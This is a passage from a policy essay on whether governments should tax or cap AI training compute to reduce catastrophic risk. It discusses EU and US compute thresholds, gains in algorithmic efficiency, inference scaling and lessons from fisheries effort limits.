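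Data centres are also capital, and Albrecht expects a tax on them to discourage investment and reduce workers' wages. He says a compute tax would raise little money because compute spending is small relative to the economy. He also thinks any legal definition of taxable compute would either let firms relabel their compute or cover everything with a processor.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, makes a similar case in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*. It argues that a compute tax would slow productivity growth and send investment abroad. It also rejects the claim that governments need the tax because AI will shrink the wages they tax now. Labour's share of national income has fallen by about 0.1% a year over the past 73 years, and ITIF calculates that the share would have to drop five percentage points in a single year before tax revenue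 fell.

These are good objections to a revenue tax, but a corrective tax is supposed to change what firms do. The standard argument for leaving inputs alone also assumes that using them does no uncorrected harm to others. On the straight-line formula from the previous section, a tax of t per unit on an activity that does h of harm changes social welfare by

½ × s × t × (2h − t)

where s is the fall in units used for each extra dollar of tax. If h is zero, any tax makes society worse off, and the loss grows with the square of the rate, as Albrecht says. But if each unit does $10 of harm, any tax below $20 leaves society better off than no tax.

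This answers the objection in principle but does not rescue a broad compute tax. When the tax charges every unit the same, h in the formula is the average harm. Imagine 1,000 equal blocks of computing, of which 999 are harmless and one does $1,000 of harm. The best uniform tax is $1 a block, and on this formula it achieves only 0.1% of the gain from an ideal tax that charged the dangerous block $1,000 and the others nothing. (That share is too pessimistic if a much smaller tax would already stop the dangerous work.)

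Albrecht also argues that the right tax rate could be below zero. Companies that buy more chips help manufacturers learn to make them better, and new uses of AI can lead to inventions that benefit others. He distrusts arguments from externalities, since people can claim whatever harm or benefit suits them. Still, if ordinary computing does outsiders more good than harm and a few training runs are very dangerous, a government has a strong reason to treat the two differently rather than tax both.

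The best tax for raising money may be among the worst for reducing catastrophic risk. In *Future tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood distinguish AI services that people consume from AI that businesses use to produce other things. As Albrecht describes their proposal, a tax on AI output would exempt sales to businesses. A chatbot's private customers would then pay the tax, while a developer using a dangerous model for its own research would pay nothing.

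In another reply to Albrecht, the blog Bayesian Investor agrees that a compute tax is inefficient in normal times, but defends a temporary one if AI replaces so many workers that the government faces a debt crisis and has nearly exhausted its other taxes. The argument is that losing some output is better than risking ruin. This is closer to the reasoning behind a catastrophic-risk tax, although the ruin here is financial.

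Albrecht's objection about relocation is harder to answer. He expects a US compute tax to send training runs to Canada, the Gulf states or wherever else computing is cheaper. Moving a run abroad relieves the people near the US data centre if the harm is a strained power grid, though it may move the problem to another town. It may not protect them at all from an engineered pandemic.

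## Training compute as the measure

Of the possible taxes on computing, a tax on training compute comes closest to singling out powerful new models. It covers only the operations used to build a model, so a developer owes no extra tax when its chatbot answers questions. Heim and Koessler defend training compute as a regulatory measure on several grounds, some of which are stronger for a threshold than for a tax or a cap.

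### How well compute tracks risk

The most important of these reasons is that compute tracks risk, but Heim and Koessler admit that compute is only loosely related to capability, and capability only loosely to risk. On some tasks larger models have done worse than smaller ones, and on others a skill has appeared suddenly as models grew. Risk also depends on how many people want to do harm and how well society can defend itself.

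The correlation between compute and risk could be much weaker than the correlation at each step between them. Nobody has measured these correlations, but suppose that, ignoring the sign, the correlation is 0.8 between compute and prediction error, between prediction error and capability, and between capability and risk, with unrelated noise at each step. The correlation between compute and risk is then 0.8³, or about 0.51, which gives an R-squared of about 0.26. That is close to the 0.29 that Jacobsen and colleagues found for fuel ratings and cars' lifetime emissions.

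Training compute is the least reliable guide to risk for specialised models. According to Heim and Koessler, AI tools for particular biological tasks, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, and the quality of their data matters much more. If compute were taxed at a rate suited to chatbots, the developer of such a tool would pay almost nothing.

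### Counting and checking the operations

Developers can count operations from their hardware, as in the earlier A100 example, or from the size of the model and the amount of training text. For a standard language model, training takes about six operations per parameter for every token of training text, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the parameters. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying the two numbers together and then by six gives about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

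Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, recommend that developers report both counts so that regulators can look for inconsistencies. They also found no standard counting method that works across different kinds of model and training. They wrote the study for the European Commission's research service, which may not share their views.

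The hardest part is deciding which operations to count. In 2024 Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training, the long initial run on a large body of data. Fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the compute, and many other companies fine-tune the same model, so counting it would mean repeated remeasurement. A year later, Heim and different co-authors recommended counting all computation that directly contributes to the released model's parameters, with specific exceptions. By then the Chinese developer DeepSeek had used roughly 20% of the compute for its R1 model on training after the initial run. A tax law written in 2024 on Heim and Koessler's advice would have left that 20% uncounted within a year.

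Cloud companies could confirm a developer's compute count, but they may resist sharing customers' data, and Erben and colleagues consider it unclear whether the EU's AI Act gives regulators the power to demand it. A developer that owns its data centres has no cloud company to confirm its figures. For now, regulators depend heavily on what developers declare. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports on an open letter from civil society groups and researchers asking the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including those about compute.

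Heim and Koessler also argue that developers cannot easily evade a compute measure, because with a given training method, less compute means a weaker model. Better methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute, but Heim and Koessler regard this as the natural progress of the field, not evasion. That distinction matters less for a tax, because developers who use less compute owe less tax either way.

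### Who would pay

Compute measures fall mainly on rich developers. Heim and Koessler estimated that the compute for a 10^26 FLOP training run cost about $70 million, and for a 10^25 run about $7 million, assuming a fairly low rental price of $1.80 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip. These estimates exclude staff and experiments. A university laboratory or small start-up would rarely spend close to either amount.

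This protection for small developers weakens over time. The amount of computing a dollar buys had been doubling about every 2.1 years, and if that pace has continued, the $70 million run would cost around $30 million by the end of 2026. A fixed FLOP limit will therefore cover smaller and smaller companies, even if models at that level have become no more dangerous.

### A measure for sorting models

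Heim and Koessler advise using compute only as a first filter. They compare compute thresholds with the US Environmental Protection Agency's practice of checking whether a contaminant exceeds some concentration before starting a full risk assessment. Their advice follows from a general rule that cruder measures should trigger duties that are cheaper and easier to undo.

A large tax on compute breaks this rule, unless the government refunds it to developers whose models turn out to be harmless. But Heim and Koessler allow an exception where the threshold is high enough to affect only a few well-resourced companies. This exception is probably the best argument for a compute tax, because if the tax applied only to the very largest runs, a mistaken charge would fall on companies that could afford it.

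### The European threshold

The EU AI Act's systemic-risk rules are aimed at general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Regulators cannot test a model that does not exist yet, so the Act uses training compute as a proxy for capability and presumes systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission expects companies to know before training starts, because large runs require them to reserve chips well in advance, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

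The developer can then try to rebut the presumption. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the developer must show, from the model's capabilities, that the model poses no systemic risk. Good safeguards would not seem to help, because they do not change what the model can do. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

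The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set a lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, as a guide to which models count as general-purpose at all. Its earlier consultation paper had suggested 10^22, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The law firm DAC Beachcroft cites the Commission's example of a model that exceeds the figure, at 10^24 FLOP, but probably falls outside the rules because it only fills in damaged or missing parts of images. The Commission concedes that compute is an "imperfect proxy" but considers it the most suitable one at present.

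Under the Act's preamble, the compute used for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training material produced by AI models) all counts toward the 10^25 threshold. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The guidelines accept estimates that the developer believes are accurate to within 30%. This margin is reasonable for a threshold, since most models are well above or below it, but if compute were taxed, a 30% error in the estimate would make the tax wrong by 30%.

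Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, demand access to models, and order a model off the market.

### Whether Europe has moved the figure

The 10^25 threshold seems to be unchanged, though the Commission can revise it without new legislation. France and Germany wanted it raised to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026), relying on a leaked internal note, listed a review among the Commission's priorities for 2026. But in April the Commission still had not committed to an update, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (European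 Commission, 2026) describes discussions with member states on 18 November about AI capabilities and incidents but doesn't mention a new threshold. That omission is weak evidence on its own, though a change would probably have been prominent news.

The number of models above the threshold keeps growing. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, identified 33 publicly disclosed models that probably used at least 10^25 FLOP and could not rule out another 22. Its list ends around the middle of 2025, so the number is almost certainly higher now. In April 2026 Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. Epoch AI also estimated that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model above 10^26 FLOP, and projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

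Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 so that regulators could concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Whether that is right depends on the threshold's purpose. Regulators who want to watch the leading developers must raise it as those developers train larger models, but catching every model above a fixed level of ability requires lowering it, because developers learn to reach that level with less compute. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, told the law firm Pinsent Masons that both trends were under way. He said that many models were probably above the threshold and that DeepSeek had reached the frontier with less compute. He wanted the threshold adjusted over time and supplemented with capability benchmarks.

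### The American thresholds

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to notify the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which partly addressed the problem of specialised tools. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the remaining American compute thresholds are in state laws.

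California's law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York amended its RAISE Act to use similar tests. The revenue test protects small companies more directly than a compute threshold does, but it also exempts a new company with little revenue and a very large training run from those duties. Illinois plans audits that could make it the first state with an outside check on what developers report.

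### A tax on each operation

A per-FLOP tax would be simple to calculate. A hypothetical rate of 70 cents per 10^18 FLOP would have doubled the cost of computing at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices. The table applies this rate to four models, using Epoch AI's compute figures. The third column taxes every operation, while the fourth exempts the first 10^25 operations of each run.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Tax on every operation | Tax above 10^25 | Allowed under a 10^26 cap? |
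|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | $5.5 million | $0 | Yes |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | $15 million | $8 million | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | $27 million | $20 million | Yes |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | $322 million | $315 million | No |

The exemption frees small developers from the tax and leaves leading developers' bills almost unchanged. It should cover the first 10^25 FLOP of every run, however large. If passing the threshold made the whole run taxable, a developer just above it would owe $7 million, and many would stop just below it.

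The tax affects a developer's decision to use more compute. A developer that expects to earn an extra $100 million by adding 10^26 FLOP to a run will do so if the extra compute costs $70 million, but not if the tax raises the cost to $140 million. A developer that expects to earn an extra $1 billion will still add the compute, and such developers are probably training the models that matter most.

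The rate would need regular revision. As computing gets cheaper, a charge of 70 cents becomes a larger share of the cost, and by late 2026 it might more than triple the price of a run instead of doubling it. Better training methods, by contrast, lower the tax due by reducing the number of taxed operations.

Tax officials would also need access to developers' records. When a developer publishes too little to calculate a model's training compute, Epoch AI estimates it from the model's test scores. It checked this method on models whose compute it knew and was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its estimate for Qwen-2.5 72B was 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly twice the true figure, which put the model above the European threshold when it was actually below. Even with good records, a 30% margin of error on Grok-3 would amount to about $97 million in tax.

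### A limit on each run or on the total

A hard cap could restrict either the size of each training run or the total compute that all developers use. A limit of 10^26 FLOP per run would have prevented Grok-3 but allowed any number of models the size of GPT-4. A limit on the total, with tradable permits, would let one rich developer buy most of the permits and train the largest model in history. Limiting each run makes more sense if catastrophic risk comes mainly from systems more capable than any built so far, and limiting the total if it comes from the number of capable models in circulation.

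A cap is harder to enforce than a tax. Officials can collect a tax after training, and charge interest if a developer pays late, but they have to enforce a cap before the developer exceeds it. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers notify regulators three to four weeks before a large run begins. A regulator enforcing a cap would have to use that time to check the plan, and then make sure that the developer did not keep training past the cap.

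A per-run cap also stops harmless runs along with dangerous ones, and no developer can pay to exceed it. That is a serious drawback if compute explains only a quarter of the variation in risk. It is easier to accept if exceeding some level of capability could be irreversible, because a tax set slightly too low might then do far more damage than a cap set slightly too strictly.

### An international limit

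The most detailed proposal for an international cap is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues, 2025). It comes from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superintelligence an extinction risk. The draft agreement, which the United States and China would lead, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of an existing model above 10^23. Governments would monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. GPT-4 used about 21 times as much compute as the ban would allow. People could still use existing models.

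To verify compliance, countries would track AI chips and place any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a facility that inspectors could monitor. An H100 has a rated speed of about 10^15 operations a second, so 16 of them running constantly would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24. A small hidden cluster could therefore do some unmonitored training but could not quickly break the main limit. The limit on clusters has to be this low because a developer with 1,600 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in about a week.

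The draft would also prohibit some AI research, including work on making training more efficient, because such work would let developers build more capable models under the same cap. This is by far the most intrusive part of the proposal, but it seems hard to avoid. According to the paper, the agreement would have been technically sufficient in 2025, but new methods could undermine it and the political will for it did not yet exist.

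### Whether dearer compute makes developers safer

A compute tax might also change how carefully developers work. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers racing to build a dangerous technology. Each developer divides its spending between performance, which improves its chance of beating its rivals, and safety, which reduces the chance of a disaster. The paper uses a computer to find the Nash equilibrium, where no developer would gain by changing its own spending alone, at different prices of compute.

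When developers are alike, a higher price for compute makes the outcome safer if and only if performance scales faster with spending than safety does. As a rough example, suppose the chance of disaster falls as the ratio of safety to performance rises, and doubling the price leads developers to use half as much compute for each. If performance is proportional to compute and safety to its square root, performance falls by 50% and safety by only 29%. The ratio rises by 41%, so disaster becomes less likely. If safety is instead proportional to compute and performance to its square root, the ratio falls by 29% and the tax makes disaster more likely.

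In the favourable case, the outcome is safer only because developers train weaker models. They buy half as much compute at twice the price, so their safety budget stays the same and achieves less.

Nobody knows which case applies to real AI development. Some safety work, such as checking one AI model's answers with another, uses a lot of compute, while much of it depends on researchers' time. A tax on training compute alone would leave the compute for safety tests untaxed, which should make spending on them more attractive. The economic model does not capture this advantage because it treats the tax as a general price increase.

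The same authors find that subsidising a developer that is much more concerned about safety than its rivals usually makes the outcome safer, but subsidising one that is only slightly more concerned often makes the outcome more dangerous. Exempting a developer from a tax on its rivals also gives it a relative advantage, although taxes and subsidies do not have identical effects. Officials who wanted to reward careful developers with a lower compute tax would therefore need to know how much more careful those developers were than their rivals, which compute records do not show.

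## How the same training compute yields more capability over time

A fixed limit on training compute restrains developers less every year, even if all of them obey it. Better algorithms and data let them build a more capable model with the same number of operations. Developers can also train a model further after the main run, train it on a stronger model's outputs, or let it use more computation for each answer. These methods usually add little to the training compute counted toward the limit. Most of this is ordinary technical progress and would happen without a tax or cap.

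### Better algorithms and data

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* illustrates gains in algorithmic efficiency by comparing two OpenAI models, GPT-3 and the much newer gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI trained both with the same amount of compute, but gpt-oss-20b does far better on a broad test of knowledge. If new methods are three times as efficient, a run of 10^25 FLOP achieves what used to take 3 × 10^25. Researchers call the larger number the run's effective compute.

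Some of the gain comes from changes in model design. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the improvement it measured (on a logarithmic scale) to the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer, which today's language models use. Most of the rest came from a better balance between a model's size and the amount of training text.

The transformer's advantage also grew with scale. According to Epoch AI's account of the experiments, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000 times, although the experiments stopped at 10^18. If later methods behave the same way, a cap far below today's largest training runs would slow the efficiency gains that weaken it, because developers could not train at the scales where new methods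 help most. But efficiency would then improve in jumps, so a cap lowered on a fixed schedule could be too strict for years and then suddenly too loose.

Better data may explain even more of the progress. Developers once trained on raw web pages, but now filter the text heavily and add material generated by other models. A tax on training operations doesn't apply to data improvements, so it gives developers a reason to spend more on them.

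### Training after the main run

Pre-training used to take about 100 times as much compute as all the training that followed it. Around September 2024 developers learned to get much more from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks such as maths problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that these methods let a developer cut pre-training compute about tenfold and keep the same performance.

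Epoch AI gives the example of one model with $200 million of pre-training and another with $20 million, each followed by $2 million of later training. A tax that doubled the price of compute would come to $202 million for the first model and $22 million for the second, though they would be equally capable.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Epoch AI thinks it very likely used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, yet it did better on many tasks, including coding and search. Each earlier GPT generation had used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue the trend.

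The comparison covers only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development, including experiments, probably rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 may well have taken more compute to develop overall. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. A tax on the final run therefore misses most of the compute developers use to find better methods.

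Epoch AI also expected the fall in training compute to be temporary. Tripling the compute used for reinforcement learning added little to total training compute while it was a tiny share, but before long it would nearly triple the total. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6, then unreleased, to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, a developer trains a small model to reproduce the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger BERT model with about 3% of its training compute. The usual count of a distilled model's training compute leaves out the compute used to train the larger model.

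If a developer could distil GPT-4 with a similar saving in compute, the new model would take about 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train. The previous section's hypothetical tax of 70 cents per 10^18 FLOP would come to about $440,000 for that model, compared with $15 million for GPT-4.

Distillation lets developers copy an existing capability with less compute, but Epoch AI notes that it doesn't let them go beyond the best existing model with the same compute. A worldwide cap that prevented anyone from training the larger model would therefore also prevent distilled copies of it. A tax is weaker because once one rich developer has paid it and trained the larger model, others may be able to get similar abilities for a small fraction of what that developer spent.

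### More computation for each answer

A model can also do better work if it uses more compute on each answer, for instance by writing out a long chain of reasoning or by trying many solutions and keeping the best. A count of training operations leaves out this inference compute. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) describes how developers can substitute one kind of compute for the other. In an example from MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could match one trained with 10^25 on a test of difficult science questions, but it needed 1.6 million tokens, about 14 times the larger model's 111,300.

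Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that this threatens any rule based on training compute. His rule of thumb is that a tenfold increase in inference compute is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training. Take a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times as much inference compute as usual, which is four tenfold increases. Then

24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8

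and the model should perform about as well as one trained with 10^26.8 FLOP, which is close to 10^27. At 70 cents per 10^18 FLOP, the developer would owe $700,000 in training tax instead of about $440 million.

This exchange has limits. Extra inference helps most where people can check an answer objectively, as in maths and programming, and many techniques stop helping after a certain point. Developers have been raising that limit, however. Ord notes that OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model.

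Heavy inference also makes a model harder to use at scale. Ord and GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* both expect that developers could run fewer copies of each new model. If each copy needs 100 times as much compute, the same chips can run only 1% as many. Anyone who stole or downloaded the weights would need that compute too. So a model that gains its abilities through inference may be less dangerous than an equally capable one that needs little compute to run, although a few determined users could still devote a lot of compute to one harmful task.

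Inference can also improve the next model. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing itself, searched through many possible moves before choosing each one. Its developers then trained it to predict the results of that search directly, and repeated the process with the stronger model. Ord thinks developers could do something similar with language models, possibly making their abilities grow explosively. A tax on training compute would cover this inference only if the law counted it as training compute.

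### Whether governments could govern inference instead

One response is to count inference compute along with training compute. Ord objects that a legal threshold would then depend on how people used a model as well as on the model. He suggests that a lower training threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, could apply to models whose later training prepared them to benefit from heavy inference, but concedes that this would be more complicated and less clear-cut.

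It is unclear what counts as a single inference run. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, points out that an AI agent can save its results for itself or another agent to use later. Osogami would instead limit how many steps an agent may take on its own.

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 tools for governing inference: 15 as deployable now, two as likely to be ready within about three years, two as needing more research, and one as speculative. The deployable tools include counting tokens, checking customers' identities, filtering outputs, limiting how fast each customer can use a model, and cutting off access. A token tax could use token counting, and a cap on usage could build on the rate limits.

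However, Ansari calls a tool "deployable" if a major provider already uses the underlying technology, even if a government could not rely on it. He rates 17 of the 20 tools inadequate against a state that runs its own models, and none fully adequate. Tax officials would have a related problem with any developer whose records they could not check. Mathematical proofs or hardware certificates showing which computation produced an output would help, but these two tools need more research, which on Ansari's scale implies a wait of roughly five to ten years. The ratings are largely one person's judgement, although a second rater checked seven of the tools and agreed exactly on five.

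Taxing training and inference at different rates would require officials to tell them apart. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the companion to Ansari's study, says that patterns of chip activity currently make this possible, but warns that the patterns may become more alike. A single rate for all compute would avoid the problem, but a harmless chatbot with a billion users would again be taxed more than a dangerous unreleased model.

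### Three estimates of how fast efficiency improves

The best-known estimate of algorithmic efficiency is that it roughly triples each year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which is a gain of about 2.8 times a year. The estimate covers only pre-training, so it leaves out the recent gains from reinforcement learning.

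A newer estimate is about six times a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 tests into one capability score, C, and modelled it as

C = k × ln(F) + b

where F is training compute, k is how strongly capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k at 0.168 from three families of Meta's Llama models, since models in one family share the same methods but differ in size. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To keep C constant, ln(F) has to fall by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or 1.77, a year. The compute needed therefore falls by a factor of e^1.77, or about six.

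This estimate ranges from no improvement to 50-fold a year. Most of the uncertainty comes from k. The Llama 2 models imply an improvement of about fourfold a year and the Llama 3.1 models about 20-fold, and Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference.

Estimates for developers who are catching up are higher still. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracked the least compute used to reach each of several capability levels among models from 2023 to 2025. That amount fell by a factor of 16 per year for the typical level, and by a factor of about 60 in a weighted average across levels. Developers who are catching up can learn from a stronger model and already know that its abilities are achievable. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate.

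The compute needed to reach a given capability level fell by a factor of about 2 to 30,000 a year, depending on the level. The highest figure partly reflects chance. Grok-3 was the first model to reach one level, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with much less compute, but nobody had improved algorithms that much in a week. Scher, the MIRI researcher who did the analysis, gave a best guess of 20 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200. A critic who considered the method unreliable still predicted that the compute needed for one level would fall thirteenfold over the following year.

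Scher also compared two of Alibaba's Qwen models, released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one used about a tenth of the training compute and did better on tests, which is equivalent to training efficiency improving about 40-fold a year. But the newer model cost more to run because it used many more tokens per answer, so some of its apparent efficiency came from moving compute from training to inference.

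Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates the overall rate at about ten times a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. Its author warns that this guess could change from day to day. Rates based on tests may also be too high if developers trained their models to do well on those tests.

### What a cap or tax would have to do to keep up

To keep the same capability out of reach, a government would have to divide its cap every year by the factor by which efficiency grew. The table starts with a cap of 10^25 FLOP and a tax of 70 cents per 10^18 FLOP.

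| Efficiency growth per year | What a fixed cap permits after two years, at the original efficiency | Cap needed after two years | The cap must halve every | Tax rate needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 7.6 months | $6.30 |
| 6 times | 36 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 4.6 months | $25.20 |
| 20 times | 400 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^22 | 2.8 months | $280 |

A cap of 10^25 FLOP would initially have ruled out GPT-4, which used about twice that much. If efficiency grew sixfold a year, then two years later developers could stay within the same cap and train a model that would originally have needed 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP, more than three quarters of what Grok-3 used. Fisheries that limited days at sea had a similar problem when crews learned to catch more fish per day.

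Errors in the estimated rate of efficiency growth would compound. Suppose the government cut the compute cap threefold each year while efficiency really grew sixfold. The cap would be four times too loose after two years and 32 times too loose after five.

A falling cap would also become much harder to enforce. MIRI's draft international agreement starts with a limit of 10^24 FLOP. If efficiency grew threefold a year, that limit would have to fall to 10^22 within about four years, and if it grew sixfold, within about two and a half. The 16 H100 chips that the draft would leave unmonitored could finish a run of that size in about a week. The draft's ban on research into more efficient training would at least delay the need to monitor clusters that small.

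The tax rates in the last column keep only the tax bill for a given capability constant. The total cost would still fall, because computing gets cheaper and the developer needs less of it. In the threefold case, a run that originally cost $7 million in computing and $7 million in tax would need only about $400,000 of computing after two years. Keeping the total at $14 million would require a tax rate of about $12 per 10^18 FLOP instead of $6.30. With sixfold growth, it would require about $50.

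These increases would hurt developers whose training methods fell behind. At $6.30, a company still using the original methods would owe $63 million instead of $7 million for a 10^25 FLOP run, although its model would be no more capable.

### Using compute to rank models at one date

Compute may still be a good way to identify the leading models at any given time, even if a fixed number of FLOP no longer indicates the same capability. When developers use similar methods, those who use more compute should get better models. Ho and colleagues found that capability rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. The developers with the most compute may also have an advantage in finding better methods. A University of Chicago team reports in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the largest past algorithmic advances needed large amounts of compute to develop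 and validate.

Training compute is an imperfect guide to which model is more capable. GPT-5 probably used less of it than GPT-4.5 but was better at many tasks. Epoch AI found that most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, while the largest training runs had been growing about fivefold a year. Some models from those large runs, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly beat rivals' best models.

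A government could still tax only runs that used, say, at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run of the past year. It would not have to estimate algorithmic efficiency, because the threshold would move with the largest run. A reader of Sammet and Wale's proposal suggested a similar levy tied to the leading model.

Like that levy, the tax would work better against loss of control than against misuse. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon stays just as dangerous after rival models have overtaken it. Epoch AI estimates that open models small enough to run on a personal computer catch up with the leading models in less than a year. The tax might therefore stop applying to new models with a dangerous ability just as people became able to run them at home.

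## What happened when fisheries limited effort instead of catch

Fisheries regulators want to limit how many fish are killed, but for decades many of them limited the number of boats, the days at sea or the size of nets instead. A compute cap is similar, since it limits the computing power developers use rather than the danger their models pose. Fisheries have had these limits long enough to show how fishing crews responded and what regulators tried next.

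### Why regulators counted boats and days

Without rules, a fishery attracts too many boats. An owner who fishes an extra day keeps the whole catch, while other owners bear most of the loss from having fewer fish in the sea. Kompas, Grafton and colleagues (2009) explain in *Development of methods and information to support the assessment of economic performance*, a report on Australian fisheries, that boats keep joining until nobody makes a profit.

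Limits on boats and fishing days looked practical because an official can count the boats in a harbour and measure a net on deck, while weighing every catch takes inspectors at every port. A limit on days also avoids the argument over how to divide a fixed catch among owners.

The standard model of a fishery is

C = q × E × S

where C is the catch, E is fishing effort, often measured in boat-days, and S is the stock, the amount of fish in the sea. The remaining term, q, is catchability, the share of the stock that one unit of effort removes. Suppose 100 boats each fish for 200 days a year, which makes 20,000 boat-days. If the stock is 50,000 tonnes and each boat-day removes one hundred-thousandth of it, the fleet catches 10,000 tonnes, or a fifth of the stock.

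The best argument for limiting effort also comes from the model. If a bad breeding year halves the stock, the same 20,000 boat-days catch only 5,000 tonnes, which is still a fifth of the stock. A fixed catch limit of 10,000 tonnes would let the fleet take two fifths. Kompas and colleagues rightly reply that managers also need to know the stock's size to choose the right number of days, but a limit on days still does less damage in a year when the stock falls and nobody notices.

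### How a cut in fishing days comes undone

Suppose the government cuts each boat's allowance from 200 days to 140. If the catch per day stays the same, the total catch falls by 30%, from 10,000 tonnes to 7,000. But the catch per day also depends on features of the boat that the government does not regulate. Owners might catch 15% more per day by fitting bigger engines that pull longer nets, another 10% with better sonar, and another 10% by hiring enough extra crew to work through the night. Together these changes raise the catch per day by 39%, which brings the total back to about 9,700 tonnes. Official figures would show a 30% cut in fishing, but the catch would have fallen by less than 3%.

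Economists call this input substitution, the replacement of a restricted input with an unrestricted one. When owners respond by overinvesting in equipment that the rules don't restrict, this is called capital stuffing. It wastes money as well as fish, because the owners in the example pay for engines, sonar and crew to catch what they used to catch without them.

Limiting one input reduces the catch less when other inputs can easily replace it. Suppose the catch per day is proportional to the amount of gear raised to the power g. To cancel a 30% cut in days, owners have to multiply their gear by (1/0.7)^(1/g). If g is 0.5, they need about twice as much gear, which many could afford. If g is 0.1, they need about 35 times as much, so the catch will fall. In *Restricted capacity and rent dissipation in a regulated open access fishery*, Deacon, Finnoff and Tschirhart (2011) reach the related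 result that, when a fishery limits boats and season length, firms' earnings depend on how easily they can replace the restricted input.

### A halibut season of three days

Officials enforced a limit on the total catch of Pacific halibut off Alaska by closing the season, and anyone could take part. A boat that caught fish faster therefore took a larger share before the closure. Kotlarov (2018), in *Development and Evolution of the Alaska Halibut and Sablefish Fisheries*, a history for the US fisheries service, reports that the season lasted about 125 days in 1975 and about 25 in 1980. By the late 1980s thousands of boats were racing one another in a season of two or three days.

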